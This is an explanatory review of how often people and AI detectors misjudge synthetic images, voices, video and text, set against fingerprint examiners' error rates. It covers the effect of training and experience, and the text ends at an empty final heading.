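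Their deeper objection is that the average error rate doesn't describe any method a laboratory could adopt and follow. ACE-V sets out an order of steps, but it doesn't specify which features an examiner must find, or how many, so each participant may have used a different standard. They also note that much of the research on error rates comes from a single partnership, between Noblis and the FBI. In 2016 a White House advisory council declared fingerprint examination valid largely on the strength of two black-box studies, FBI-Noblis and Miami-Dade. They say psychologists wouldn't base a broad policy on so few studies.

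The defenders reasonably argue that casework could produce fewer errors than the tests, because researchers chose many of the pairs to be hard and measured individuals working alone, without the colleagues and checks that a laboratory can provide. Casework could also produce more errors, because real examiners may be tired or hurried, or may know that the police already suspect someone. The studies deliberately removed both the laboratory safeguards and these sources of error, so they can't show which effect is larger.

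Black-box studies miss errors that occur even when the examiner's conclusion is correct. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases* examines fingerprint reports in the cases of people whom courts later cleared. Where the first and last reports disagreed, the most common problem, in 23 cases, was that nobody had given the examiner the right person's prints to compare. In James Blackmon's case, examiners correctly reported that a print from the bathroom where the crime took place wasn't his, but they couldn't say whose it was. He was convicted of murder in 1988 and cleared in 2019 after examiners matched the print to another man. In 12 other cases, someone failed to pass on a result that would have helped the accused. Peter Dombrowski's conviction for armed robbery stood for years while the prosecution held a report showing that prints on bottles the robber had touched weren't his.

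## How often are untrained people wrong about synthetic images, voices, video and text?

In recent tests that report both kinds of error, untrained people mistook between 15% and 69% of synthetic items for genuine ones, and between 14% and 44% of genuine items for synthetic ones. Much of this variation comes from the items the researchers chose, so an average across tests is a poor guide to how likely people are to misjudge a particular photograph or phone call.

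*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers, with 86,155 participants, on how well people detect deepfakes, a common name for synthetic media made to pass as real. People were right 55.5% of the time, with a margin of error from 48.9% to 62.1%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The preprint, *As good as chance*, gives averages of 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, none of them clearly above chance. The audio average came from only eight results, and its margin of error ran from 38% to 83%.

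The preprint also reports a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. In a test with equal numbers of genuine and synthetic items, someone who caught 39% of the synthetic ones and scored 55.5% overall would have correctly identified 72% of the genuine ones. This estimate is rough because the 39% and 55.5% figures come from slightly different sets of results, but it suggests that people judged most items to be genuine.

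Later reviews have found almost the same average. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies of still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants, and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, which was above chance. Participants again missed synthetic faces more often than they mistook real ones for fakes. But results differed greatly between studies and varied with the year of publication, the type of fake and the way participants answered. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, also found widely varying results across 40 earlier studies, because researchers had measured performance in many different ways.

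Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 and judged them too different to average. People clearly beat chance in all 3 results for voices, but in only 3 of 7 for images and 2 of 24 for text. These counts probably make people look worse than they are, because Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of people in a study. Twenty people who read 50 texts each would get the same wide margin as 20 people who made one guess each.

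### Photographs submitted as evidence

Tan and colleagues' experiment on photographs of damaged goods is the most relevant measurement for insurers and small-claims courts. They collected 200 real photographs, 20 in each of ten categories such as car damage, spoiled food and receipts, and avoided professionally staged pictures. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators each made one picture from every description. The full set, SLED-1400, contains the real photographs and all 1,200 synthetic pictures, not just the most convincing ones.

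Of the 205 people who started the test, 136 finished it. They had no forensic training, and almost all of those who explained their answers wrote in Chinese. Each judged ten real and ten synthetic images, knowing that some might be synthetic. Excluding the 5.4% of answers that were "unsure", participants were right 64.8% of the time. They mistook 34.6% of the synthetic images for real and 35.8% of the real images for synthetic.

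With a hit rate of 65.4% and a false-alarm rate of 35.8%, sensitivity is

d′ = Z(0.654) − Z(0.358) = 0.40 + 0.36 = 0.76

and the criterion, c, is −0.02. Participants therefore had almost no leaning towards either answer, and their trouble was in telling the two kinds of image apart. Fingerprint examiners in the 2011 FBI-Noblis study had a d′ of about 3.3 on their own, different task.

How many synthetic images people missed depended heavily on which generator had made them:

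| Generator | Company | Missed by people | d′ for people | Missed by AI models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | Alibaba | 7.0% | 1.84 | 2.4% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | Tencent | 16.9% | 1.32 | 13.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | Google | 37.6% | 0.68 | 59.7% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 47.5% | 0.43 | 85.2% |
| Flux-2-Max | Black Forest Labs | 49.0% | 0.39 | 80.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | Google | 51.5% | 0.33 | 94.1% |

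Participants had some ability to tell Gemini-3-Pro-Image pictures from real photographs, although Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% detection rate as no better than chance. The right comparison is with the 35.8% of real photographs that participants wrongly called synthetic, not with 50%, because people who couldn't tell the two apart would call both synthetic equally often. An insurer would still find this ability of little use, since participants missed about half the fakes and rejected more than a third of the real photographs.

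The type of error participants made varied with the subject of the picture. They called 51.3% of real receipts synthetic and missed 29.1% of the synthetic ones. For damaged electronics, they called 31.2% of real pictures synthetic and missed 43.1% of the synthetic ones. Sensitivity was fairly similar, with a d′ of 0.52 for receipts and 0.66 for electronics. But the criterion was −0.29 for receipts, which indicates a bias toward answering "synthetic", and 0.16 for electronics, which indicates a bias toward answering "real".

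Participants' written reasons help explain why they were suspicious of receipts. People who wrongly judged a real receipt to be fake pointed to creases, warping and uneven alignment, all of which are normal in crumpled thermal paper. One complained that the receipt was "not a clean rectangle". Telling participants to look harder for odd lettering would probably not have helped, because they were already doing that.

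Participants had some idea of when they were likely to be right. Their accuracy was about 30% when they rated their confidence 2 out of 7 and 82% when they rated it 7. The fastest fifth of answers (median 12 seconds) were 72.0% correct, while the slowest fifth (median about two minutes) were 60.6% correct, probably because people spent longest on the images they couldn't decide about.

The researchers also gave all 1,400 images to four general-purpose AI models from late 2025. None of the models called a real photograph synthetic, but they missed between 42% and 68% of the synthetic images, so their threshold for answering "synthetic" was evidently very strict. They also made different mistakes from people. One participant called a picture of burnt toast with freshly diced tomatoes synthetic, reasoning that nobody would serve the two together, while all four models called it real. Three programs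 built specifically to detect synthetic images did far worse than the general models, and the best caught only 9% of the synthetic images.

### Why people do much better on some pictures

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, got a much more encouraging result. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 adults each judged ten real and ten synthetic portraits in an online game and were right 85.2% of the time on average. The real portraits came from FFHQ, a public collection of face photographs. ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 each made a synthetic version of every real portrait.

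In a follow-up on the same portraits, people again made both kinds of error at nearly equal rates. They mistook 15.3% of the synthetic portraits for real and 14.3% of the real ones for synthetic (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*).

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested whether 165 people could tell synthetic pictures of men and women from real ones, and found an accuracy of 54%. The synthetic pictures came from Midjourney v7. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept only the most realistic results, reasoning that people who post such pictures online do the same.

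The synthetic faces that were hardest to detect came from an older generator, StyleGAN2, which NVIDIA released years before ChatGPT-4o could generate faces. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 2,203 students at the University of Florida to rate 200 faces each, half of them made with StyleGAN2. The students mistook 69% of the synthetic faces for real ones.

| Study | Synthetic pictures | Misses | False alarms | d′ |
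|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 15.3% | 14.3% | 2.09 |
| Tan and colleagues | Damage and receipts from six generators | 34.6% | 35.8% | 0.76 |
| Pavão | Hand-picked people from Midjourney v7 | 48.2% | 44.2% | 0.19 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Faces from StyleGAN2 | 69% | 33% | about 0 |

Detection rates vary partly because of the generator. Even among the portraits that people found easy, those from ChatGPT-4o were harder to catch than those from Imagen 3. People using phones caught 79.9% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 88.3% of the Imagen 3 portraits. In a study by Högemann and colleagues, which Ramos includes, people caught 63.7% of synthetic images of landscapes and buildings overall, but only 29% of those from the generator FLUX.1-dev.

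Faces from newer generators aren't always harder to detect, though. Both the Florida researchers and Kim and Kim took their real faces from the FFHQ collection, yet people caught about 85% of Kim and Kim's 2025 portraits and only 31% of the Florida researchers' older StyleGAN2 faces. One likely reason is that StyleGAN2 was trained on FFHQ itself and only produces faces that resemble those in the collection. ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 are general tools that worked from a written description, and many participants said they relied on a painting-like look or an odd skin texture. The Florida researchers had also removed any synthetic face with a visible flaw.

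Choosing which pictures to show people can change a result as much as changing the generator can. Tan and colleagues kept every picture the generators made, while Pavão kept only the best. Even within Pavão's hand-picked set, the share of people who judged each picture correctly ranged from 26% to 87%, so dropping the ten easiest or hardest pictures would have changed the overall result. The hand-picked test may be the more realistic of the two for deliberate fraud, because a fraudster can also make twenty pictures of a dented door and send the best one.

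Accuracy also depends on what the images show. Kim and colleagues describe their task as narrow and clean, because every picture shows a single face. A viewer who notices painting-like skin in one portrait can look for it in the next. In the damage photographs, a wilted plant might follow a cracked phone, and a clue that helped with one may be useless for the other.

Differences between participants and between their devices mattered less on average, but a lot for some groups. In the portrait game, accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among people in their sixties, and people on computers did 3.7 percentage points better than people on phones. Motivation may also have mattered. Kim and Kim's volunteers judged 20 portraits and received a score, whereas the Florida students rated 200 faces for course credit. This might explain why the students also did worse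 on real photographs, rejecting 33% of them, compared with 14% in the game.

AI models have improved quickly at judging the same portraits. In June 2026, the best of 14 models did about as well as adults in their twenties and thirties. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every synthetic portrait but labeled 22.7% of the real ones synthetic, a higher false-alarm rate than people had.

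### Voices

People have usually done best at judging voices, the only medium in which researchers have repeated a large test with the same method. In the 2021 version, 472 people listened to fakes from 13 systems. Müller and Choong (2026) repeated the test with 1,768 listeners and 138 systems in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*.

The test is a public online game. In each round the listener hears one English clip, which is equally likely to be real or fake, and may replay it before answering "real" or "fake". The game then shows the right answer. It chooses fakes partly by difficulty, playing fewer clips from a speech-generation system if listeners have found its fakes easy to detect. Both versions worked this way.

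| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Misses | 27.1% | 28.8% |
| False alarms | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| c | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the signs of a fake but have become more sceptical of all recordings.

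The signal detection figures suggest that this is only half right. Listeners grew more suspicious, but they also became worse at telling fake clips from genuine ones. If they had kept their old sensitivity (d′ = 1.21) while wrongly rejecting 35.9% of genuine clips, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%. With their reduced sensitivity and no bias towards either answer, both error rates would have risen to about 32%. Because they leaned towards "fake", misses stayed near the old level and nearly all of the added errors were on genuine speech.

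Some of the change may also come from the recordings. The genuine clips in 2026 came from three different collections, and if they were noisier or more varied than those of 2021, people would have rejected more of them without becoming more suspicious. The players chose to take part and were mostly young, and some may have played both times. A shift in public attitudes is a reasonable reading of the results, but they don't establish it. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a related video experiment with 100 people, found that realistic AI videos disturbed viewers' confidence in authentic ones.

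The figure for fakes stayed steady while the mix of clips changed, and some kinds of clip were harder to detect than others. Listeners missed 38.7% of the clips from commercial services such as ElevenLabs and 34.1% of those from systems built like language models, which dominate open-source speech software. They missed about a quarter of the clips from two older or simpler families of software. The commercial services are among the easiest for a fraudster to use, so the overall miss rate of 28.8% is probably too low for scam calls. That rate also includes answers from people who had practised. Players were right 67.0% of the time in their first five rounds, compared with 71.0% among those who had played more than 15. A detection program that the researchers ran alongside the game scored 94.5%.

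Most telephone fraud depends on a different mistake, in which the victim believes the caller is someone they know. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested for this mistake in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from two short recordings each. Then 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't mention that any of the voices might be artificial.

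When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, ordinary listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time. They were much better at telling two people apart. When the clips came from different people with similar voices, the typical listener said "same" for only 11% of the pairs.

Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They knew what to listen for and had heard two examples of each kind. They mistook 39.2% of the clones for real voices and 32.6% of the real voices for clones, for a d′ of about 0.72. Listeners in the first experiment, like someone answering the telephone, had no such warning.

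In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), human speakers and commercial AI voices read the same four scam-call openings, about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a prize, in a calm and an urgent tone. Twenty-two listeners judged the 16 clips and were right 37.5% of the time. The researchers counted every "unsure" as wrong, so someone who picked at random among "human", "AI" and "unsure" would have scored about 33%. Calling the result below chance, as they do by comparing it with 50%, is therefore misleading. The d′ close to zero is better evidence that listeners had little or no ability to tell the human and AI voices apart. But the study used only two human speakers and two AI voices, which is too few to say much about voices in general.

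Listeners explained that they took "um", pauses and small stumbles as signs of a human speaker, although the researchers had scripted the same stumbles for humans and machines. They also took smooth or monotonous delivery as a sign of a machine, and so mistook some humans for machines. A few reasoned that banks use automated calls anyway, which has no bearing on how a voice sounds. More listeners called the clip human than AI for six of the eight AI clips, often with confidence.

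### Video

The Florida researchers, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, also showed 1,901 students 70 ten-second videos of a person talking to the camera. Half of the clips were genuine, and in the other half software had altered the person's face or replaced it with someone else's. About half of the students watched with the sound off. Overall, the students were right 63% of the time. They misjudged 25% of the genuine clips and 50% of the fakes, which gives a d′ of 0.67 and a c of 0.34. Unlike the people in the damage-photograph test, they were clearly biased towards answering "real".

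Students who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking, felt less cheerful or were more comfortable with technology did slightly better. Together, all the measured characteristics accounted for about 10% of the variation between students.

In its press release, *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*, the university reported that people outperform AI on video. The study supports that only for the two programs it tested, one of which called 86% of the genuine videos fake. The researchers had deliberately chosen programs that hadn't been trained on this collection of clips. The clips were also old, taken from the Deepfake Detection Challenge collection published in 2020. Each fake was made by altering a recording of a real person in a real room, whereas a current generator can invent the whole scene.

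There are fewer results for videos made with AI generators. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), researchers showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 synthetic ones, which they had made with Google's Veo 3 and two other tools. Viewers judged 36% of the real clips to be synthetic. They missed 21% of the synthetic clips animated from a still picture, 51% of those that extended a real scene beyond its edges, and 57% of those generated from a written description alone. For the last group, d′ is only about 0.2. There were just six clips of each synthetic kind, so one unusually convincing clip could noticeably shift the miss rates.

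As with the photographs, accuracy depended on the subject. Viewers judged film and historical scenes more accurately than nature scenes, and often mistook real nature scenes for AI.

### Text

Written text gives people the fewest clues to whether it is synthetic. According to the summary of earlier work in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), 4,600 people in six experiments correctly judged whether short self-presentations were AI-generated only 50% to 52% of the time. Poetry readers were right 46.6% of the time, and they preferred the AI-generated poems for rhythm and beauty.

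Among the newer results that Ramos lists, 151 consumers judged 53.2% of restaurant reviews correctly, and 565 students and other American adults performed at chance when judging whether social media accounts were bots. The highest accuracy from a large group of ordinary readers was 66%, among 576 Hungarians who read short narratives in their own language. Language models may write less natural Hungarian than English, which would make their text easier to detect, but the stories may also have differed in other ways.

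Most of these figures combine the two kinds of error. In one test that reported them separately, 63 university lecturers mistook 43% of machine-written academic excerpts for human writing and 36% of human-written ones for machine writing. Lecturers read student work as part of their job, so their error rates may not apply to ordinary readers.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) appears to be the largest recent test of how well people recognize machine-written news, with 1,054 participants and six language models. Participants rated each text on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and their average ratings for machine and human texts were almost the same. But about 98% of the texts were machine-written, so the study provides very little evidence about how often people mistake human writing for machine writing. The paper also reports only 2,318 judgments, although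 it states that each participant judged at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270. The result agrees with the rest of the research, but it is weaker evidence than the study's size suggests.

Readers go wrong partly because they trust the wrong clues. *LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people take personal pronouns as a sign of a human author, although a language model can just as easily write "I" and "my". People who use language models for writing every day appear to be much better at telling human text from machine text, at least in non-fiction.

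Warning people about synthetic media may help them recognize it more than any clue in the media itself. Ramos describes an experiment by Kober and colleagues in which women exchanged messages with either a person or a chatbot. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. Only 21 women took part, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Most studies of synthetic media warn their participants, but a customer reading restaurant reviews gets no such warning. Published miss rates may therefore be lower than those in everyday life.

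### Why no single error rate exists

The 34.6% miss rate for damage photographs is an average over six generators, which Tan and colleagues used in roughly equal shares. Insurers are unlikely to receive that mixture. The same participants would have missed about 12% of the synthetic images if all of them had come from the two generators whose images were easiest to detect, and about 46% if all had come from the four hardest.

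Researchers also influence measured accuracy when they choose individual items. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of videos from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, first tested 58 videos on 100 people, then used each video's estimated difficulty to help choose the final 42. This is sensible for an experiment about confidence and sharing, but any accuracy measured on those 42 videos would partly reflect how they were chosen.

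False-alarm rates also depend on which genuine items a study uses. People judged half of the real receipts to be fake, but only about a quarter of the real product defects. If Müller and Choong are right that people grow more suspicious as they hear more about fakes, the false-alarm rate for the same recording can rise over the years.

How a test asks the question also affects what it measures. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and asked which one GPT-4o had written. Participants could compare the two texts, knowing that exactly one was synthetic, but a person judging a single email can't. Each wrong answer also both missed the synthetic text and falsely flagged the human one, so the test can't show which error people would make with a single text.

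Fingerprint researchers also choose which pairs to include, but the FBI and Noblis could still compare their results with those from 14 years earlier. Synthetic media generators, by contrast, change within months. Tan and colleagues expect newer models to alter their exact figures within weeks, and Kim and Kim call their own result a snapshot of July 2025. A claims handler may receive a picture from a generator released this autumn, for which nobody has yet measured a miss rate.

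## Do training and experience help people detect synthetic media?

Short courses can help people detect synthetic images, but the gains are usually modest and may fade within weeks. Experience in policing or intelligence work alone has shown little clear benefit. Some people who use language models for writing every day do much better at detecting synthetic text. The majority verdict of five of them was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

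Fingerprint examiners are trained and most people who judge synthetic media are not, which probably explains part of the examiners' lower error rates. Black-box studies can't confirm this because they test people who are already examiners, and people with a good eye may be more likely to enter the profession and stay in it. Handwriting examiners with longer training were more cautious, but years on the job made no clear difference. A course for claims handlers would have the same effect as examiners' training only if people can learn to detect synthetic media in the same way.

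### Why fingerprint expertise lasts

People learn to tell similar things apart by eye when the distinguishing features stay the same, they see plenty of examples, and somebody tells them when they are wrong. Friction ridges form before birth and keep their arrangement for life unless deeply scarred. Pressure and smearing distort prints in much the same ways as they did thirty years ago, so examiners can keep using what they learned as trainees. Instructors can also make as many practice pairs as they like from known fingers and tell trainees the answers.

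Much of that feedback stops when casework begins, because the examiner rarely learns for certain who left a print. This may be one reason experience made so little difference in most of the black-box studies.

Anyone with a generator and a camera can produce hundreds of synthetic and real pictures, with known answers, for trainees to practice on. But the flaws that trainees learn to spot may disappear in the generator's next version. Counting fingers was a good test when generators often drew hands with six, but it catches much less once they draw five. Rules based on physics stay valid, since a shadow that points the wrong way will always be a fault, but they too catch fewer fakes as generators improve.

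Claims handlers also get poor feedback at work. Fraudsters who have been paid don't reveal the fraud, and honest and dishonest claimants both complain when a claim is refused. A handler could therefore judge photographs for ten years without finding out which judgments were wrong.

### A half-hour course for intelligence analysts

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 intelligence analysts who worked for the US government in 2024. They cite a December 2025 incident as a reason to study professionals who act on what they see. Network Rail halted trains in the north of England after someone posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged bridge in Lancaster, and the safety checks delayed 32 services.

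Each analyst judged 40 images, took a 30-minute remote course, and judged 40 more. They could zoom in and spent an average of 27 seconds on each image. The full set contained 47 real photographs of people and 50 synthetic images, nearly all in pairs that matched in subject and pose.

The course covered five kinds of flaw: impossible anatomy, an overly polished style, objects that couldn't work, violations of physics, and scenes that made no cultural or historical sense. The instructor showed 50 synthetic images and seven real ones. The real images had ordinary faults, such as compression damage and uneven focus, so that the analysts would learn that a fault doesn't prove an image is synthetic.

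The researchers used a crossover design. They divided the images into sets A and B, and randomly assigned some analysts to judge A before the course and B after it, and the others to do the reverse. Trained and untrained analysts therefore judged the same images, which separates the effect of the course from any difference in difficulty between the sets.

Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy started at 72% and rose by 9 percentage points after a training course, with an uncertainty range of 2.7 to 15.4 points. They report a gain of 14.2 points on real photographs but only 4 points on synthetic ones, which could be due to chance. This pattern would be unusual, because such courses more often make people suspicious of real pictures.

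The regression table in the paper points to a different conclusion. Adding up its rounded coefficients gives the accuracy of untrained and trained analysts on each set:

| Images | Untrained | Trained | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, set A | 72% | 78% | 6 |
| All, set B | 68% | 73% | 5 |
| Real, set A | 67% | 71% | 4 |
| Real, set B | 61% | 63% | 2 |
| Synthetic, set A | 78% | 87% | 9 |
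| Synthetic, set B | 77% | 84% | 7 |

The reported 9 points are the difference between two improvements. Analysts who began with set B moved to an easier set and rose 10 points, from 68% to 78%, while those who began with set A moved to a harder set and rose 1 point, from 72% to 73%. If the course helped everyone equally, subtracting one improvement from the other cancels out its effect and leaves only twice the difference in difficulty between the sets.

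Trained analysts scored 5 or 6 points higher than untrained analysts on the same images. The difference was larger on synthetic images (about 8 points) than on real ones (about 3).

Other results in the paper fit the smaller gain. Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36, and the criterion (c) moved by −0.12, a slight shift towards answering "AI-generated" that could be chance. A shift in that direction would be odd if the analysts had mainly become better at accepting real photographs. The course still appears to have worked, since the rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be chance and the analysts didn't raise more false alarms.

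Analysts with no experience of digital forensics started at 62.7% and gained 9.2 points. Those with less than a year's experience started at 74.5% and gained 5.4 points, and those with more than a year's started at 73.9% and gained 2.0. The most experienced analysts may already have known what the course taught. But each group had only about ten people, and the margin of error for the most experienced ran from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 8.3.

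Experience as an intelligence analyst gave no apparent advantage. Before the course, the analysts scored slightly lower than members of the public, who had scored about 75% on the larger collection from which the researchers took the images.

The analysts took the second test straight after the course, so the results don't show how long the gain lasts. No analysts took both tests without the course, so some of the gain could come from practice. The synthetic images came from generators available by 2024, including Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly, and the course taught the flaws of those generators. An analyst who takes the course today may be learning to spot faults that newer generators seldom produce.

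### When training raises suspicion

People who learn only what fakes look like may start to mistake real media for fakes. Kamali and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on synthetic faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) report in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* that Chen and colleagues attributed the drop to the lack of real faces in the training.

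Geissler and colleagues gave five groups different kinds of short training and compared them with a group that had none. The 1,112 American participants each judged ten synthetic images and five real ones, and were invited back two weeks later to judge 15 new images.

| Training | Synthetic images caught | Real images recognized | Synthetic images caught two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
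| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| Tips with example pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| Game of finding the error | 65.7% | 81.4% | 61.5% |
| Ten practice images with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| Explanation of how generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 64.0% |

Only the two kinds of tips clearly helped. Tips with example pictures helped most, raising the share of fakes people caught by 13 points, from a baseline of 61%. Part of that gain came from greater suspicion, since people who saw the example pictures also called more real images synthetic (20.0%, against 16.0% with no training). If their ability to tell the two kinds of image apart had not changed, the extra suspicion would have raised the share of fakes they caught to about 67%. The other 7 points came from an improvement in that ability.

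Geissler and colleagues conclude that their training didn't make people more sceptical of real images, but their statistical test was inconclusive, so it doesn't show that there was no effect. A second experiment, with 561 people, gives better support for this conclusion in the case of tips with example pictures. The tips again raised the share of synthetic images caught by about 13 percentage points, and recognition of real images stayed at 83%. But the game reduced recognition of real images from 83% to 75%.

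After two weeks, none of the trained groups in the main experiment was reliably better than the untrained group. In the second experiment, people who had seen the example pictures still caught 77.5% of synthetic images, compared with 68.9% for the untrained group. The benefit can therefore last beyond the day of the course, but it doesn't always.

It is surprising that practice with feedback did not help, since feedback is central to how people learn most perceptual skills. Ten images may be too few. Geissler and colleagues cite earlier work in which people practised on 128 faces with feedback and improved, but still ended close to chance. Neither exercise resembles the months or years a fingerprint trainee spends comparing prints under supervision, so these results are not evidence against long practice.

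### One investigator and 150 images

Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) report a much higher score in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, which compared free detection tools with a professional investigator experienced in analysing images and video for law enforcement. The investigator judged 90 synthetic and 60 real images without knowing which were which, and could zoom in but not use filters or other software.

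The investigator was right on 94% of the images, compared with 79% for the best of three AI classifiers. The investigator's published rates imply 5 misses and 4 false alarms, for a d′ of about 3.1, close to the 3.3 of fingerprint examiners on fingerprints. When the investigator caught fakes that the classifiers had missed, the clue was most often a fault in the eyes or mouth, such as irises of different colours or teeth with no gaps between them.

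One investigator's score can't establish that experienced investigators are the most reliable single resource for detecting deepfakes, though Rettinger and colleagues say it confirms this. With 150 images, even this investigator's own accuracy is uncertain, from about 89% to 97%, and a colleague with the same career might score far lower. The researchers also didn't show the images to untrained people. Untrained volunteers in Kim and Kim's online game scored 85% on portraits, so some of the investigator's success may be due to easy images.

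The real photographs came from existing collections and the synthetic images from other sources, so differences in style or picture quality may also have helped. The generators included Midjourney v6 and several older systems, such as StyleGAN3 and StarGAN2. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues were more cautious in a later conference abstract, saying only that the investigator's measured accuracy was higher than every classifier's. The original paper calls for tests with more evaluators.

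### People who are good with faces

Super-recognizers are exceptionally good at recognizing faces, and police forces have taken an interest in them. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ability extends to spotting AI-generated faces. Participants saw 80 real faces and 80 made with StyleGAN3, one at a time, and had up to ten seconds to judge each one. Separate groups first took a five-minute course that pointed out flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth and gave feedback on practice faces.

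| Group | Synthetic faces caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, untrained | 31% | −0.49 |
| Ordinary people, trained | 51% | −0.07 |
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 0.74 |

A negative d′ means that people called real faces synthetic more often than they called synthetic faces synthetic. Untrained super-recognizers didn't do this, but they still performed only at chance. The course raised ordinary people to chance and made super-recognizers moderately good at telling the faces apart. It also removed both groups' bias towards answering "real", which accounts for some of the extra fakes they caught.

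Super-recognizers gained about as much from the course as ordinary people did. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognizers' advantage doesn't come from noticing the flaws, because if it did, they would have had less to learn. The advantage also remained when participants had to pick the synthetic face from a real and a synthetic one shown side by side. Trained super-recognizers were right on 64% of these pairs and trained ordinary people on 48%.

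In an earlier study, untrained super-recognizers did better than chance on faces from StyleGAN2, the previous version of the generator. Gray and colleagues take the lower scores on StyleGAN3 as a sign that newer faces are harder to detect. But the choice of faces may matter as much as the generator version, because Chen and colleagues' StyleGAN3 faces had more visible flaws than their StyleGAN2 faces. The five-minute course teaches people about flaws, so it can only help them detect faces that have some.

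Skill at recognizing faces made no clear difference to how well people detected deepfake videos. Ramon, Vowels and Groh (2024), in *Deepfake Detection in Super-Recognizers and Police Officers*, tested super-recognizers, Berlin police officers and members of the public on videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. In one test, 193 people picked the fake from pairs of videos. In another, 132 people judged videos one at a time. Super-recognizers did no better than others by the researchers' strict statistical standard.

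The officers had also taken a demanding test of face recognition based on real police images. Their ranking on it was almost unrelated to their ranking at detecting deepfakes, with correlations of 0.12 for pairs and −0.03 for single videos. An officer who is good at recognizing a suspect may therefore be no better than other officers at judging whether a video of the suspect is genuine. Ramon and colleagues caution that the videos were old and that movement may have given everybody useful clues, so the result may not hold for current still images.

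### Trained listeners

Phoneticians study the sounds of speech, and some compare voices for the courts. There is little evidence on whether their training helps them detect cloned voices. *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 native Spanish speakers, 11 of whom had studied linguistics. The listeners heard 40 real recordings and 40 copies made with ElevenLabs, half in Spanish and half in Japanese.

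Listeners were right 60% of the time overall. Those with linguistic training did slightly better, equivalent to about 6 percentage points for an average listener, but a gap of that size could easily be chance in such a small group. Listeners counted as trained if they had at least enrolled in a linguistics degree, so the experiment can't show how well a professional forensic phonetician would do.

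Knowing the language mattered more. Listeners judged 66% of the Spanish clips correctly and 55% of the Japanese ones. They did best on Spanish celebrity interviews (74.5%), perhaps because software has trouble copying the hesitations and broken words of spontaneous speech. Recognizing the celebrity's voice made no significant difference.

Teaching listeners specific clues has been less successful. In *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features*, Bhalli, Naqvi and colleagues (2024) gave students a 15- to 20-minute lesson on five features: pitch, pauses, audible breaths, overall sound quality, and the small burst of air in consonants such as "p" and "t". Two language experts had chosen these features by listening to 344 real and fake clips, and labels based on the features had already improved detection software.

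The 99 students who took the lesson judged 20 clips before it and again a month later, and their accuracy rose by only 1 percentage point. A comparison group of 32 students, who read a short article about audio deepfakes instead, improved by 4 points. The lesson clearly didn't produce a large gain, but this is weak evidence that the article was better, because the comparison group was small and the test had only four real clips.

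The lesson seems to have made students more likely to call a clip fake when they were in doubt. Of the 353 clips they had marked "unsure" in the first test, they correctly identified 85% of the fake ones in the second test but only about 20% of the real ones. Their accuracy on real speech didn't fall overall, so the added suspicion was mainly confined to clips they had already found difficult. Twenty minutes of instruction is apparently not always enough for people to reliably hear a feature that software can measure.

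### Frequent users of language models

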